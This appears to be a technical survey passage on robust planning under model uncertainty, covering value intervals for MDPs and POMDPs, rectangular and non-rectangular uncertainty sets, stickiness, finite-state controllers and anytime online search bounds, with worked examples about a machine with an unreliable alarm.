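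The planner must also decide which states belong on the list. Asadi and colleagues fix the possible next states for each action in advance, so nature can change their probabilities but cannot add new ones. A plain total variation set doesn't have this restriction, so the list must also include states with a reference probability of zero.

With a continuous state space, the planner cannot sort all the next states. A second formula for the same worst case replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number η:

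max over η of { η − E[max(η − V, 0)] − ρ(η − v_min) }

The expectation uses the reference model, and v_min is the lowest value nature can reach. In the example, η = 10 gives 10 − 3.2 − 3 = 3.8. No other η gives a higher number, so even a poor choice produces a valid lower bound. Shazman and colleagues use a formula of this kind when they estimate the expectation from sampled next states. They assume a failure state with value zero exists, so v_min is zero. If no reward is negative, a planner can use zero for v_min without that assumption, and the lower bound remains valid but may be looser.

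### Interval Markov decision processes

An interval Markov decision process, like the bounded-parameter MDPs of Givan, Leach and Dean, gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. In a special case, every probability may be off by up to the same amount.

Solving the inner problem again requires only sorting. The planner first gives every next state its lower limit, then hands out the remaining probability. For the worst case, it fills the state with the lowest value up to its upper limit, then the next lowest, until the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the three states with values 10, 6 and 0 have limits of 0.45 to 0.70, 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.25. The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25. In the worst case, 0.15 goes to the state with value 0 and 0.10 to the state with value 6, for an expected value of 6.3. In the best case, all 0.25 goes to the state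 with value 10, for an expected value of 8.2.

*Robust Combination of Local Controllers* (Guestrin and Ormoneit, 2001) describes how Givan, Leach and Dean used such updates to plan. Each round updates an upper and a lower bound on the cost of every state, and each update picks the action with the lowest cost. The two updates may pick different actions, so the resulting bounds may not belong to any one policy. To get a value interval for a given policy, the planner must use that policy's action in both updates.

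Guestrin and Ormoneit also warn that separate limits on each probability can make the bounds too wide to tell good policies from bad ones, because small errors add up over many next states. If ten next states each have a probability of 0.10, with limits of 0.05 and 0.15, the worst case moves 0.05 from each of the five best states to the five worst. That shifts 0.25 in total, although no single probability is off by more than 0.05. They suggest sets shaped by the likelihood of the data, which are tighter but require solving a harder optimisation problem at each update.

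Interval models are now a common tool for certifying controllers. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, consider systems such as a car that must reach a target area without entering unsafe areas. They divide the continuous range of positions and steering angles into cells and treat each cell as one state. Transition probabilities vary within a cell, so the model uses intervals wide enough to cover all their values. The intervals therefore come from simplifying a known system rather than from a lack of data. A policy's value is its probability of reaching the target safely, and the lower bound on that value is guaranteed to hold for the real system.

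Each action in the finite model represents a range of control inputs, so the guarantee covers every controller that stays within the permitted ranges. A second controller can then choose among those inputs at run time, for example to save energy. In the experiments, this reduced costs and lowered the guaranteed probability of success only slightly. The task has no discounting or time limit, so the convergence argument above doesn't apply. Updates that start from zero still give valid lower bounds, because the value after n updates is the worst-case probability of success within n steps.

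### Exact answers

Repeated updates can approximate the ends of the interval to any desired accuracy, but they take longer as γ approaches 1. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes up to 66 updates at γ = 0.9 and up to 688 at γ = 0.99. Two other methods compute the ends exactly.

Policy iteration, which planners normally use to improve an agent's policy, can also improve nature's choices. The planner starts with any model in the set and solves the ordinary Bellman equations for it. It then uses the resulting values to find the worst distribution for each state, solves the equations for this new model, and repeats until the distributions stop changing. For the visible machine, the reference model gives a good machine the higher value, so nature switches to probabilities of 0.15 and 0.45. A good machine still has the higher value under the new model, so the calculation ends after one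 change with the exact answer of 7.89.

Asadi and colleagues prove that this method is fast for two types of rectangular set. One limits the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation distance), and the other limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single probability. For a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds grows at most slightly faster than the cube of the number of states. The method is strongly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. The proof was new for L1 sets and improved on an earlier result for L∞ sets. In tests that also searched for the best policy, on four standard problems with up to 256 states, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits, several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

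The other exact method is linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The planner looks for the largest values V that satisfy

V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)

for every state s and every allowed distribution P. This gives infinitely many inequalities, but Suilen and Pérez show how to replace them with a small finite number if linear inequalities also define the uncertainty set. Interval, L1 and L∞ sets all have this form. The method runs in polynomial time even when γ is close to 1. It is also strongly polynomial if the algorithm that solves the linear program is.

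Suilen and Pérez tested the linear program as part of a search for the best policy. On a problem with 10,000 states, the search took about 390 seconds with the linear program and 5,300 with repeated updates. With 160,000 states, the linear program ran out of memory and the updates reached the two-hour time limit. However, these tests used a special kind of uncertainty set, and each update had to solve a small linear program for every state and action. Updates that only need sorting would take much less time, so the comparison is weak evidence about total variation sets.

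Exact evaluation is harder for sets with a curved boundary. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. If nature may move by up to 0.1 in L2 distance, the worst case in the three-state example is

6.8 − 0.1 × √(152/3) ≈ 6.09

The number under the root is the sum of the squared differences between the three values and their average. In a larger model, a policy's value can contain a sum of many such roots. Asadi and colleagues show that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. They describe the square-root problem as open since 1976. A sum of roots can lie extremely close to the threshold, and nobody knew a good limit on how many digits might be needed to compare the two. Asadi and colleagues also prove similar results for Lp distances with any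 whole number p above 1.

This hardness matters only for exact comparisons, so a planner who needs the value to three decimal places can still use repeated updates with an L2 set.

### Rectangularity and two coin flips

All of these methods depend on rectangularity, which can make the interval much wider than the planner's knowledge justifies. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability h between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone flips it twice, and the payoff is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. If h is the same for both flips, the expected payoff is 2h(1 − h), so the value interval runs from 0.48 (at h = 0.4 or 0.6) to 0.50 (at h = 0.5).

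A rectangular set allows h to differ after heads and after tails. The payoff requires the second toss to differ from the first, so its probability is lowest when h is 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. This gives a lower bound of 0.40 whatever the first result was. Swapping the two values of h gives an upper bound of 0.60. The interval from 0.40 to 0.60 is ten times as wide as the one for a fixed coin.

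Most of the extra width comes from letting h depend on the first result. If each flip could use a different coin, but both coins had to be chosen in advance, the interval would run only from 0.48 to 0.52.

The rectangular interval is still correct, because the rectangular set includes every model with a single fixed h. But the set also includes models the planner knows are impossible. This happens whenever one unknown quantity affects several states. For example, rain makes every road in a city slippery, but a rectangular set lets nature choose wet or dry separately for each road, whichever is worse for the driver.

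In an s-rectangular set, which lies between these extremes, nature chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in a state can depend on each other. This dependence can matter if the policy randomises, but makes no difference if the policy always takes the same action in a given state and nature can use its whole allowance on that action. Suppose a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, and both lead to the three states with values 10, 6 and 0 in the reference model. If nature can move 0.3 of the probability for each action, the expected next value falls to 3.8. If it can move only 0.3 in total across both actions, the average loss is halved and the expected value falls only to 5.3. The robust Bellman equation still works, with nature minimising the average over the policy's actions. Ho and colleagues give a fast update for L1 sets of this type.

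### Hardness for general sets

Without rectangularity, no efficient method works for every uncertainty set unless P = NP. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding a given policy's lowest value is strongly NP-hard, meaning it remains hard even if all the numbers in the problem are small. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates the theorem and adds that it holds even for convex sets defined by linear inequalities. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can even approximate the lowest value to an accuracy of ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ε).

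The proof turns 0/1 integer programming, a known hard problem, into a policy evaluation. In 0/1 integer programming, each variable must be 0 or 1, and the variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The proof makes the variables into unknown transition probabilities and includes the inequalities in the uncertainty set. It also uses a very large reward to push nature towards probabilities close to 0 or 1. The reward in the coin game would have a similar effect if h could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the expected payoff 2h(1 − h) is lowest at 0 and 1. The agent has only one action in each state, so all of the difficulty lies in nature's choice of probabilities.

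The theorem concerns problems with many linked probabilities. If a single unknown number determines the whole model, as with the coin, the planner can calculate the policy's value for many possibilities for that number and find where it is lowest.

For larger problems, a planner can still bound the robust value from both sides. Replacing the uncertainty set with a rectangular set that contains it gives a lower bound. Evaluating the policy in any model from the original set gives an upper bound, because the robust value is the lowest value over that set. For the coin, the rectangular set gives 0.40 and a fixed coin with h = 0.4 gives 0.48, so the robust value lies between them. Only the lower bound can serve as the lower end of a value interval, because even a search that tries many models may miss the worst one.

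### One error budget for the whole model

Some non-rectangular sets are easier. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating a policy when a single L1 budget limits the error of the whole model. The error can be divided among the states and actions in any way within this budget, but it cannot be as large as possible everywhere at once.

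An earlier preprint from the same group, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), explains the approach. Once nature has decided how much of the budget each state and action receives, the remaining set is rectangular. In such a set, nature shifts every next-state distribution in the same direction, away from the best states and towards the worst, by an amount proportional to its share of the budget. If b lists the shares and k is the direction, the policy's value falls by

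γ (k · v)(d · b) / (1 + γ k · v_b)

Here, in the reference model, v contains the policy's values and d contains the expected discounted visits to each state and action. v_b contains the values the policy would have if the shares b were its rewards. The planner can therefore search for the worst b and k without re-evaluating the policy for every candidate model. The preprint uses a binary search, where each step tests whether any b and k can cause at least a given loss. Twenty steps narrow the range of possible losses by a factor of about a million.

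The formula also suggests why L1 budgets are easy to handle. For a fixed direction k, the loss is a ratio of two linear functions of b, and such a ratio is always largest when one state-action pair receives the entire budget. The planner can therefore check the pairs one at a time.

Suppose the two probabilities of the visible machine can be off by 0.05 in total rather than 0.05 each, which is an L1 budget of 0.1. If the whole error is in the failure probability, the formula gives a loss of 0.56 and a value of 8.03. If it is all in the repair probability, the value is 8.49, and an even split gives 8.24. The robust value is therefore 8.03, compared with 7.89 when each probability had its own limit. The upper end of the interval falls from 9.30 to 9.24.

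The benefit can be much greater in large models. Kumar and colleagues compare a ball, representing a shared L2 budget, with the smallest box around it, representing separate limits. Most of a high-dimensional box lies near its corners, where many probabilities have large errors at once. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25 percent of the box. However, the difference in volume overstates the effect on the value interval. If 100 small errors affect the value equally and independently, separate limits make the interval about ten times as wide as a shared L2 budget does. A planner can use the shared budget only if there is evidence for it, because limits on individual errors don't rule out many large errors at once.

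The results for L2 budgets are also less secure than those for L1 budgets. Each step of the binary search requires solving another optimisation problem, and for L2 the preprint's method does so only approximately. In the experiments, this method found much larger losses than random sampling did in the same time. But a standard local optimiser, which sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, found slightly larger losses on average. A larger loss means a worse model, so the preprint's method must sometimes have missed the worst case. In those cases, its result is too high to be a guaranteed lower bound.

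The preprint's derivation also assumes that the budget is too small to make any probability negative. This requires the reference model to give every state a positive probability after every action. Many models don't meet this condition, including the original machine model, in which a faulty machine never becomes good again. For such a model, a planner can use a rectangular set that contains every model the shared budget allows, and accept a wider interval.

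## What changes when the agent cannot see the state?

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the policy chooses its action based on the current state. An agent that cannot see the state chooses based on its history, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state. The planner can account for this by including the agent's memory, which may be a belief or a node of a finite-state controller, in the state. The bounds then depend on how much of the history can influence the choice of transition model and on when that choice is fixed.

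### Updating beliefs with the wrong model

When planners know the model, they can solve a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. When they don't, they could apply the robust Bellman equation to these beliefs and use the worst transition probabilities at each one, but the transition probabilities also appear in the belief update. If planners change them there too, the calculation assumes that the agent knows the worst-case probabilities. A real agent doesn't know them and keeps updating its beliefs with the reference model.

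For example, the best policy for p = 0.10 restarts the machine in period 2 if silence follows an alarm, because the operator then calculates a fault probability of 0.196, just under the limit of 0.2. If p is really 0.15, the operator still calculates 0.196 and restarts the machine, but the true probability of a fault is 0.29, and running the machine loses 0.45 on average.

The correct calculation changes p in the world but not in the operator's belief update, and it gives the operator's policy a value between 2.073 and 2.549. If the planner also uses p = 0.15 in the belief update, the operator calculates a belief of 0.29 and leaves the machine off. This gives a value of 2.114, which is not a valid lower bound because the policy the operator actually follows is worth only 2.073.

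The robust equation on beliefs also lets nature choose again at every belief. Since the belief reflects what the agent has observed, nature can react to those observations. This may be realistic if the failure rate changes from day to day, but not if it comes from a fixed manufacturing defect, which doesn't get worse when an alarm sounds. The extra freedom can widen the interval, although it doesn't in the machine example.

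### Osogami's convexity result

Partial observability also makes computation harder. Takayuki Osogami points out in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2015) that existing methods for robust MDPs rely on a finite number of states, whereas a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs. When the model is known and the horizon is finite, planners can handle this because the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief, so a finite list of linear functions describes it completely. Osogami proved that the best robust value is also convex.

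Suppose the operator has two periods left, believes that the machine is faulty with probability b, and knows that p is between 0.05 and 0.15. Three plans are worth considering:

| Plan | Worst-case value | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|
| Run now, and run again if the alarm stays silent | 1.645 − 6.445b | below 0.20 |
| Stop now, and run next period if the alarm stays silent | 0.645 − 1.445b | between 0.20 and 0.45 |
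| Stop in both periods | 0 | above 0.45 |

Each plan's worst-case value is a straight line in the belief because nature can choose separately for each hidden state. The planner can find the worst case for a machine that is good now and for one that is faulty now, and average the two with the belief as weights. The best robust value at each belief is the maximum of the plans' lines, which makes the value function convex. An algorithm can calculate the best line at a few beliefs and use those lines as a lower bound everywhere else.

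Researchers had studied POMDPs with imprecise probabilities by 2007, and Yaodong Ni and Zhi-Qiang Liu defined bounded-parameter POMDPs in 2008. In a seminar, Suilen nevertheless credits Osogami's later paper with first defining robust POMDPs.

### A chain of states and memory nodes

Finite-state controllers avoid the infinite set of beliefs. If a controller is at node n and the world is in state s, the pair (s, n) contains everything that matters for the future. The controller's action follows from n, so no choices remain for the agent. The pairs form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random without any decisions. Its transition probabilities are

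P(s′, n′ | s, n) = P(s′ | s, a) · Σ Z(o | a, s′)

where a is the action at node n, and the sum runs over the observations o that move the controller from n to n′. This is the product chain of the POMDP and the controller.

For the policy that stops for good at the first alarm, the chain has four pairs. The two with a stopped machine both earn nothing from then on, so we can merge them:

| From | To good, running | To faulty, running | To stopped |
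|---|---|---|---|
| Good, running | 0.9(1 − p) | 0.2p | 0.1 + 0.7p |
| Faulty, running | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If p can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the entries in the first row become the intervals 0.765 to 0.855, 0.01 to 0.03, and 0.135 to 0.205. The planner then has an interval Markov chain and can bound the chain's value with the sorting method for interval models.

In the last period, the three situations are worth 1, −4 and 0. Nature's worst choice gives "faulty, running" its upper limit of 0.03 and "good, running" its lower limit of 0.765, and the remaining 0.205 goes to "stopped". One period earlier, a good running machine is therefore worth 1 + 0.765 − 0.03 × 4 = 1.645, and a faulty running one is worth −4 − 0.2 × 4 = −4.8. At the start, the policy is worth

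1 + 0.765 × 1.645 − 0.03 × 4.8 = 2.114

This is the same lower bound as before, and the best case gives 2.504 in the same way. Treating the three intervals as separate does not loosen the bound here, because the worst-case values in all three correspond to a single p of 0.15.

The controller updates its memory by the same rule in every model, so this calculation cannot give the agent knowledge of p. The calculation also works for the operator who updates beliefs with the reference model. Only a few beliefs can occur in three periods, so each can serve as a memory node, with a separate copy for each period.

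In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) evaluate controllers with this kind of chain. They assume that each state determines its observation. The model can still represent noisy sensors by including "good with a silent alarm" and "good with a sounding alarm" as separate states. An error in the alarm's assumed reliability then becomes an error in the transition probabilities, which the chain can already handle.

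The bounds from the product chain can be too cautious because they allow the transition probabilities for the same state and action to vary with the agent's memory node. In the coin game, for example, an agent who bets that the two flips will differ has to remember the first result. On the product chain, the coin's bias on the second flip can depend on that memory, so it can favor or oppose the bet. This gives the rectangular interval of 0.40 to 0.60 again, although a coin with a fixed bias allows only 0.48 to 0.50.

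Galesloot and colleagues prove that a policy's worst-case value on the product chain is never better than its worst-case value when nature's choices cannot depend on the memory. They accept the looser bound because they found no clear way to force nature to make the same choice at every memory node while keeping the calculation fast.

### The rules of the game against nature

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust POMDP as a game between the agent and nature, and shows that the result depends on rules that earlier papers often left implicit.

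One rule concerns "stickiness". With full stickiness, nature chooses all the unknown probabilities at the start and must keep them, while with zero stickiness it can choose again at every step. For example, a delivery drone may drift off course because of a dented rotor blade or changing wind. The dented blade calls for full stickiness because it causes a constant but unknown drift, whereas changing wind calls for zero stickiness.

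Partial stickiness is the intermediate case. Suppose a city tries different positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, and later makes the positions permanent. The probability of detection can change until the city decides on the permanent positions, and is fixed from then on.

The order of play decides whether nature sees the agent's current action before choosing the probabilities for that step. Bovy and colleagues allow private observations, which only one player receives, and public ones, which both receive. The agent never sees nature's choices directly. Nature sees the agent's past actions and may also see the agent's memory, as it does in the game that corresponds to the product chain.

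If the agent sees the state and the uncertainty set is rectangular, stickiness does not change the robust value, because nature gains nothing by reacting to the past. When the state is hidden, the agent usually needs memory, and nature can gain by reacting to the same history.

### How stickiness changes the value

Bovy and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which the agent receives one of two signals and then picks action a or b. Unknown probabilities p and q, each between 0.1 and 0.9, determine which action pays. After signal 1 the agent could be in either of two situations and can't tell which:

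| Signal | Probability | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 200 with probability p | 100 with probability 1 − p |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100 with probability 1 − q | 200 with probability q |
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 with probability 1 − q | 200 with probability q |

If the agent picks a with probability x after signal 1 and y after signal 2, its value is

[45(1 − x) + 5x + (135x − 45)p + (10 − 15x)q] + [50y + (100 − 150y)q]

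The first bracket belongs to signal 1 and the second to signal 2. With full stickiness, q must be the same in both. The agent's best policy is x = 1/3 and y = 0.7, which guarantees 66⅔. Under this policy, a low q reduces the agent's payoff after signal 1 and increases it by the same amount after signal 2, so nature gains nothing by changing q.

With zero stickiness, nature can choose q after seeing the signal. It sets q to 0.1 after signal 1. After signal 2, it sets q to 1/3, which makes both actions equally good, so the agent can no longer recover the loss. The agent's best policy is x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, and the guaranteed value falls to 65½.

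The difference can be larger for a given policy. The policy with x = 1/3 and y = 0.7 is worth 66⅔ for every fixed p and q, so its value interval is a single point. If nature can choose p and q again after each signal, the same formula gives an interval from 62⅔ to 70⅔.

The order of play has an even larger effect in their second example. Action a pays 300 with probability p and action b pays 300 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before choosing p, it picks 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b, and no policy can guarantee more than 30. If nature must choose first, the agent can guarantee 150 by picking each action half the time. The value interval for this policy is the single point 150 when nature chooses first, but runs from 30 to 270 when nature sees the action.

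This second example has no hidden state. The order matters because the same p affects both actions, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Bovy and colleagues also give an example where the order matters even though nature's choices for different actions are independent.

An extension of the first example tested an intermediate rule, under which a probability sticks only once it may have affected a transition. The best guaranteed value was 74.03 with full stickiness, 71.90 with the intermediate rule and 70.85 with zero stickiness.

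### Choosing the rules

Most earlier methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, including Osogami's, use zero stickiness and let the agent move first. Two convex optimisation methods from 2020 and 2021 use full stickiness and let nature move first. One 2018 paper mixes the two approaches by describing a single unknown model that stays fixed but using an algorithm that lets nature choose again at every step. For a given policy, the algorithm's lower bound is still valid for the fixed model, but it may be lower than necessary.

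The reverse mistake, assuming a constant drift when the wind actually changes, is more serious because the true value can fall below the calculated lower bound. A planner who is unsure about the rules can assume that nature has as much freedom and information as might be realistic, which can only widen the interval.

Stickiness also matters for sensor errors. Kraske and colleagues use a sticky version when they calculate the largest observation error a policy can tolerate.

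Bovy and colleagues also show that a robust POMDP is equivalent to a partially observable stochastic game, a standard model of two players acting with limited information. For a finite horizon, they prove that the game has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. This guarantees that a best robust policy exists. They left the infinite-horizon discounted case open. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the same kind of game for goals that concern an endless run, such as returning to a charging station repeatedly.

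### A value interval is not an optimality gap

Once the planner has fixed the agent's policy, only nature still has choices to make, so finding the worst case is a planning problem for nature alone. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a policy by solving an equivalent MDP, and reports that the method is accurate in its experiments.

In some robust POMDPs, a planner can find the best policy by considering only a restricted class of strategies for nature, so good results on these problems are weak evidence that a method can cope with a more capable nature. Krale and colleagues also constructed three benchmarks that require a richer class, and their experiments confirmed that planners cannot solve them by assuming a naive nature.

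Evaluating a policy gives its worst-case (robust) value but does not show how much better another policy could do. An upper bound on the robust value of every policy limits this. The policy's optimality gap, the amount by which it falls short of the best robust policy, is at most the difference between that bound and the policy's own robust value. Krale and colleagues adapted two well-known upper bounds for ordinary POMDPs to the robust case.

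The machine example shows how different the width of a value interval and the optimality gap can be. The policy of stopping for good has a value interval from 2.114 to 2.504, a width of 0.39, but its optimality gap is zero. Even an operator who knew that p was 0.15 could not earn more than 2.114 on average, so no policy can have a higher robust value. The policy that sometimes restarts the machine has a robust value of 2.073, so its gap is 0.041.

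An upper bound on the best robust value is therefore a different quantity from the upper end of a policy's value interval. A better policy can close the optimality gap, but the interval may stay just as wide.

Upper bounds on the best robust value can be loose. A simple way to get one is to assume the operator can see the state. If p is 0.15, an operator who sees the machine's state runs it only when it is good and earns 1 + 0.85 + 0.7225, or about 2.57. With this bound, we can conclude only that the optimality gap of the stop-for-good policy is at most 0.46, although the true gap is zero.

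### Training a controller against its worst model

An exact evaluation also helps in the search for a better controller. Galesloot and colleagues alternate between training a controller for one model and finding a model in which that controller does badly. A later version of their work appeared at the ECAI conference in 2025. Each round has four steps:

1. A fast approximate method computes a policy for the current model, and the program simulates it 256 times for up to 200 steps.
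2. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns to imitate the policy.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the network's internal states into a small number of memory nodes, which turns the network into a finite-state controller.
4. The program bounds the controller's worst-case cost on the product chain and uses the results to pick a new model for the next round.

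The third step is necessary because nobody can calculate the neural network's expected cost directly. Simulation only estimates it, while the product chain gives a guaranteed bound for the controller.

The product chain may use different probabilities at different memory nodes, so its worst case need not correspond to any single model in the uncertainty set. A linear program that forces the probabilities to be the same at every node provides a model for training. This model is a heuristic choice and may not be the worst single model, but that doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from the chain.

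They tested the method on four problems with between about 4,000 and 14,000 states. In the aircraft problem, the agent must avoid a collision without knowing exactly how likely the pilot is to respond or the other aircraft is to change direction. Both probabilities lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other three, the agent moves on a grid and has to avoid, escape or catch another robot. Each move may take the robot several steps instead of one, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. All values are costs, so lower is better and the worst-case bound is an upper bound:

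| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost, median of 20 runs | 103.30 | 18.51 | 37.61 | 56.20 |
| Worst-case cost, best of 20 runs | 102.03 | 18.16 | 36.65 | 34.95 |
| Lowest worst-case cost if the agent could see the state | 94.24 | 18.05 | 31.19 | 16.99 |

The last row bounds how far each controller can be from optimal. In Avoid, the best controller is within 0.11 of the cost that an agent able to see the full state could guarantee, so it is almost optimal. In Intercept, the best controller has a cost about twice the bound. The controller may be poor or the bound may be loose, because the agent has to search for the other robot. The approximate method in the first step handles this search badly, and the bound ignores it.

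An earlier method optimises a controller with a fixed number of nodes. More memory often made its results worse, perhaps because it had more variables to optimise and got stuck on poor solutions. In the aircraft problem, for example, it guaranteed a cost of 116.03 with three nodes and 116.58 with nine. The new method's results hardly changed with the amount of memory, but the earlier method did better than the new one in Intercept with three nodes.

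The evidence that training on bad models helps is mixed. For comparison, Galesloot and colleagues also trained controllers only on a model from the middle of the uncertainty set. When both used the same clustering method, training on bad models lowered the median worst-case cost from 105.91 to 102.95 in the aircraft problem and from 110.47 to 79.71 in Intercept, but raised it from 18.83 to 20.19 in Avoid and from 36.64 to 37.96 in Evade.

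The guarantee also takes time to compute. With nine memory nodes, the aircraft problem has a product chain of about 122,000 pairs. In the slowest configuration, training took almost three hours on average, compared with about 19 minutes for the earlier method with three nodes. Most of those three hours went into evaluating controllers on the chain.

### Finite sets of models

Sometimes the planner has a list of possible models instead of an interval for each probability. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who disagree about how to model a problem. The experts' models share states, actions and observations, but may differ in transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards.

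A given controller is simple to evaluate on a short list of models. The planner builds a product chain for each model and computes the controller's value, and the lowest and highest values are the ends of the value interval. If one expert believes that the machine's failure probability is 0.05 and another believes that it is 0.15, the policy of stopping for good is worth 2.504 under the first model and 2.114 under the second. The uncertainty set doesn't have to be rectangular, because nature picks one complete model at the start.

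Finding the best policy is harder, because the agent may learn from its observations which expert is right. The planner can treat the identity of the correct model as part of the hidden state. Nature then chooses only the starting belief, including the probability of each expert's model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* calls the general form of this problem an adversarial-belief POMDP and solves it by combining linear programming with a standard search method for POMDPs. It also shows that any list of expert models can be converted into one where the models differ only in their transitions, or only in their observations.

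A list of possible models can be too long to check one by one. A system with 17 uncertain features, each with two options, has 131,072 possible models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, to find the worst model without checking each one separately.

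The method relies on many models behaving identically in most states. For example, if an obstacle may stand in different places on a grid, the models differ only in moves near those places. The program merges the transitions that the models share and lets nature choose among the remaining variants. Because nature can combine variants from different models, the resulting value is no higher than that of the worst real model in the group. If this lower bound is above the value of a model that the program has already found, no model in the group can be the worst, and a verifier can rule out the whole group at once.

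The full algorithm alternates between finding the worst model and adjusting the controller to do better in it. The researchers tested it on six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 models. They also trained controllers on random samples of ten models and then calculated their worst-case values over the complete sets. On a grid with several obstacles and about 12,000 possible models, one such sample gave these results (higher is better):

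| Training method | Worst of the 10 sampled models | Worst of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller trained on a single model | −180 | −284 |
| One controller trained on the average of the ten | −173 | −230 |
| New method, using only the ten | −149 | −220 |
| New method, using all models | | −206 |

The lowest value across sampled models is not a safe lower bound. The third controller never scored below −149 in the ten sampled models, but its true worst case was −220.

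The benefit of searching the complete set depended on the problem. In the largest problem, the best alternative method reached 64 percent of the new method's worst-case value. In a network problem with 140 models, one alternative did about 7 percent better than the new method. A small sample is more likely to include the important models when there are fewer models in total.

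## How can a planner compute bounds online from a partial search tree?

The methods in the last two sections compute a value for every state, or for every pair of state and memory node. With millions of states this can take too long, and most of the computation goes into situations the agent will never meet. An online planner starts from the current state and looks a limited number of steps ahead. It takes one action, observes the result and plans again.

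Online planners usually build a search tree. The root is the current state, each available action is a branch, and each action branches again into the next states it can lead to. With 4 actions and 10 possible next states per action, a complete tree has about 100 million paths after five steps. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only part of this tree. Each simulation starts at the root, selects actions that look promising or have rarely been tried, and samples the next states from the model. It adds any new state to the tree and updates the values along the path.

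A partial tree leaves out any outcome that was never simulated. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 100 random draws about 90 percent of the time, and it may be the one that destroys the robot. Standard MCTS estimates approach the right values as the number of simulations grows, but the planner has no measure of their error when time runs out. The missing outcome may also be much more likely than the reference model predicts.

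### Charging for the missing probability

*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2025) solves the problem of missing outcomes for a planner that knows the model exactly. The method applies to POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations. The planner must be able to look up the probability of each sampled state and observation, so a simulator that only produces random outcomes is not enough.

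The tree contains a set of trajectories, which are sequences of hidden states, actions and observations. The planner calculates the probability of each one and adds up the rewards, weighted by these probabilities. It does not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, so the shortfall shows how much the tree is missing. For the upper bound, the planner assumes that a trajectory earns the highest possible reward in every period after it leaves the tree. For the lower bound, it assumes the lowest possible reward:

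V_tree + r_min · M ≤ V ≤ V_tree + r_max · M

Here V_tree is the weighted sum of rewards inside the tree, and M is the expected number of periods outside it.

In the example of the machine with the unreliable alarm, the failure probability is 0.10 and the policy is to stop for good at the first alarm. The tree contains every case except those in which the machine turns faulty and the alarm misses the fault. The probability that the machine is running and good is 1, 0.81 and 0.656 in the three periods, so V_tree is 2.466. A missed fault has probability 0.02 at the first transition, which puts two periods outside the tree, and 0.0162 at the second, which puts one outside, so M is 2(0.02) + 0.0162, or about 0.056. Rewards lie between −4 and 1, so the lower bound is V_tree − 4M = 2.241 and the upper bound is V_tree + M = 2.522. The exact value is 2.305.

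Rescaling would treat the missing cases like the sampled ones. That would be too optimistic here because the tree contains no run of a faulty machine.

These bounds are deterministic, meaning they hold with certainty for any choice of trajectories, including an unlucky random sample. They are also "anytime" bounds, because the planner can stop the search at any moment and still have a correct interval.

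The planner can also bound the value of the best policy by taking the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among the actions at each node. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the first action cannot be optimal, and the planner can prune it from the search. When only one action is left at the root, that action is the best one, and the planner can stop even though the tree is incomplete.

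If the planner samples hidden states as well as observations, the bounds hold only at the root. Bounding the value at a later node would require the exact belief at that node, which depends on hidden states that the planner may not have sampled. The planner therefore records how much each node contributes to the value at the root.

Barenboim and Indelman added their bounds to POMCP, a widely used planner that applies MCTS to POMDPs. One version uses the bounds only to choose the final action, and the other also uses them to decide where to search. With a horizon of 15, the average total rewards on four standard test problems were:

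| | Tiger | Rock Sample | Navigate to Goal | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | −5.59 | 5.69 | 68.45 | −12.49 |
| Bounds for the final action only | −1.05 | 7.86 | 62.37 | −12.13 |
| Bounds for the search as well | 1.53 | 8.50 | 61.21 | −11.97 |

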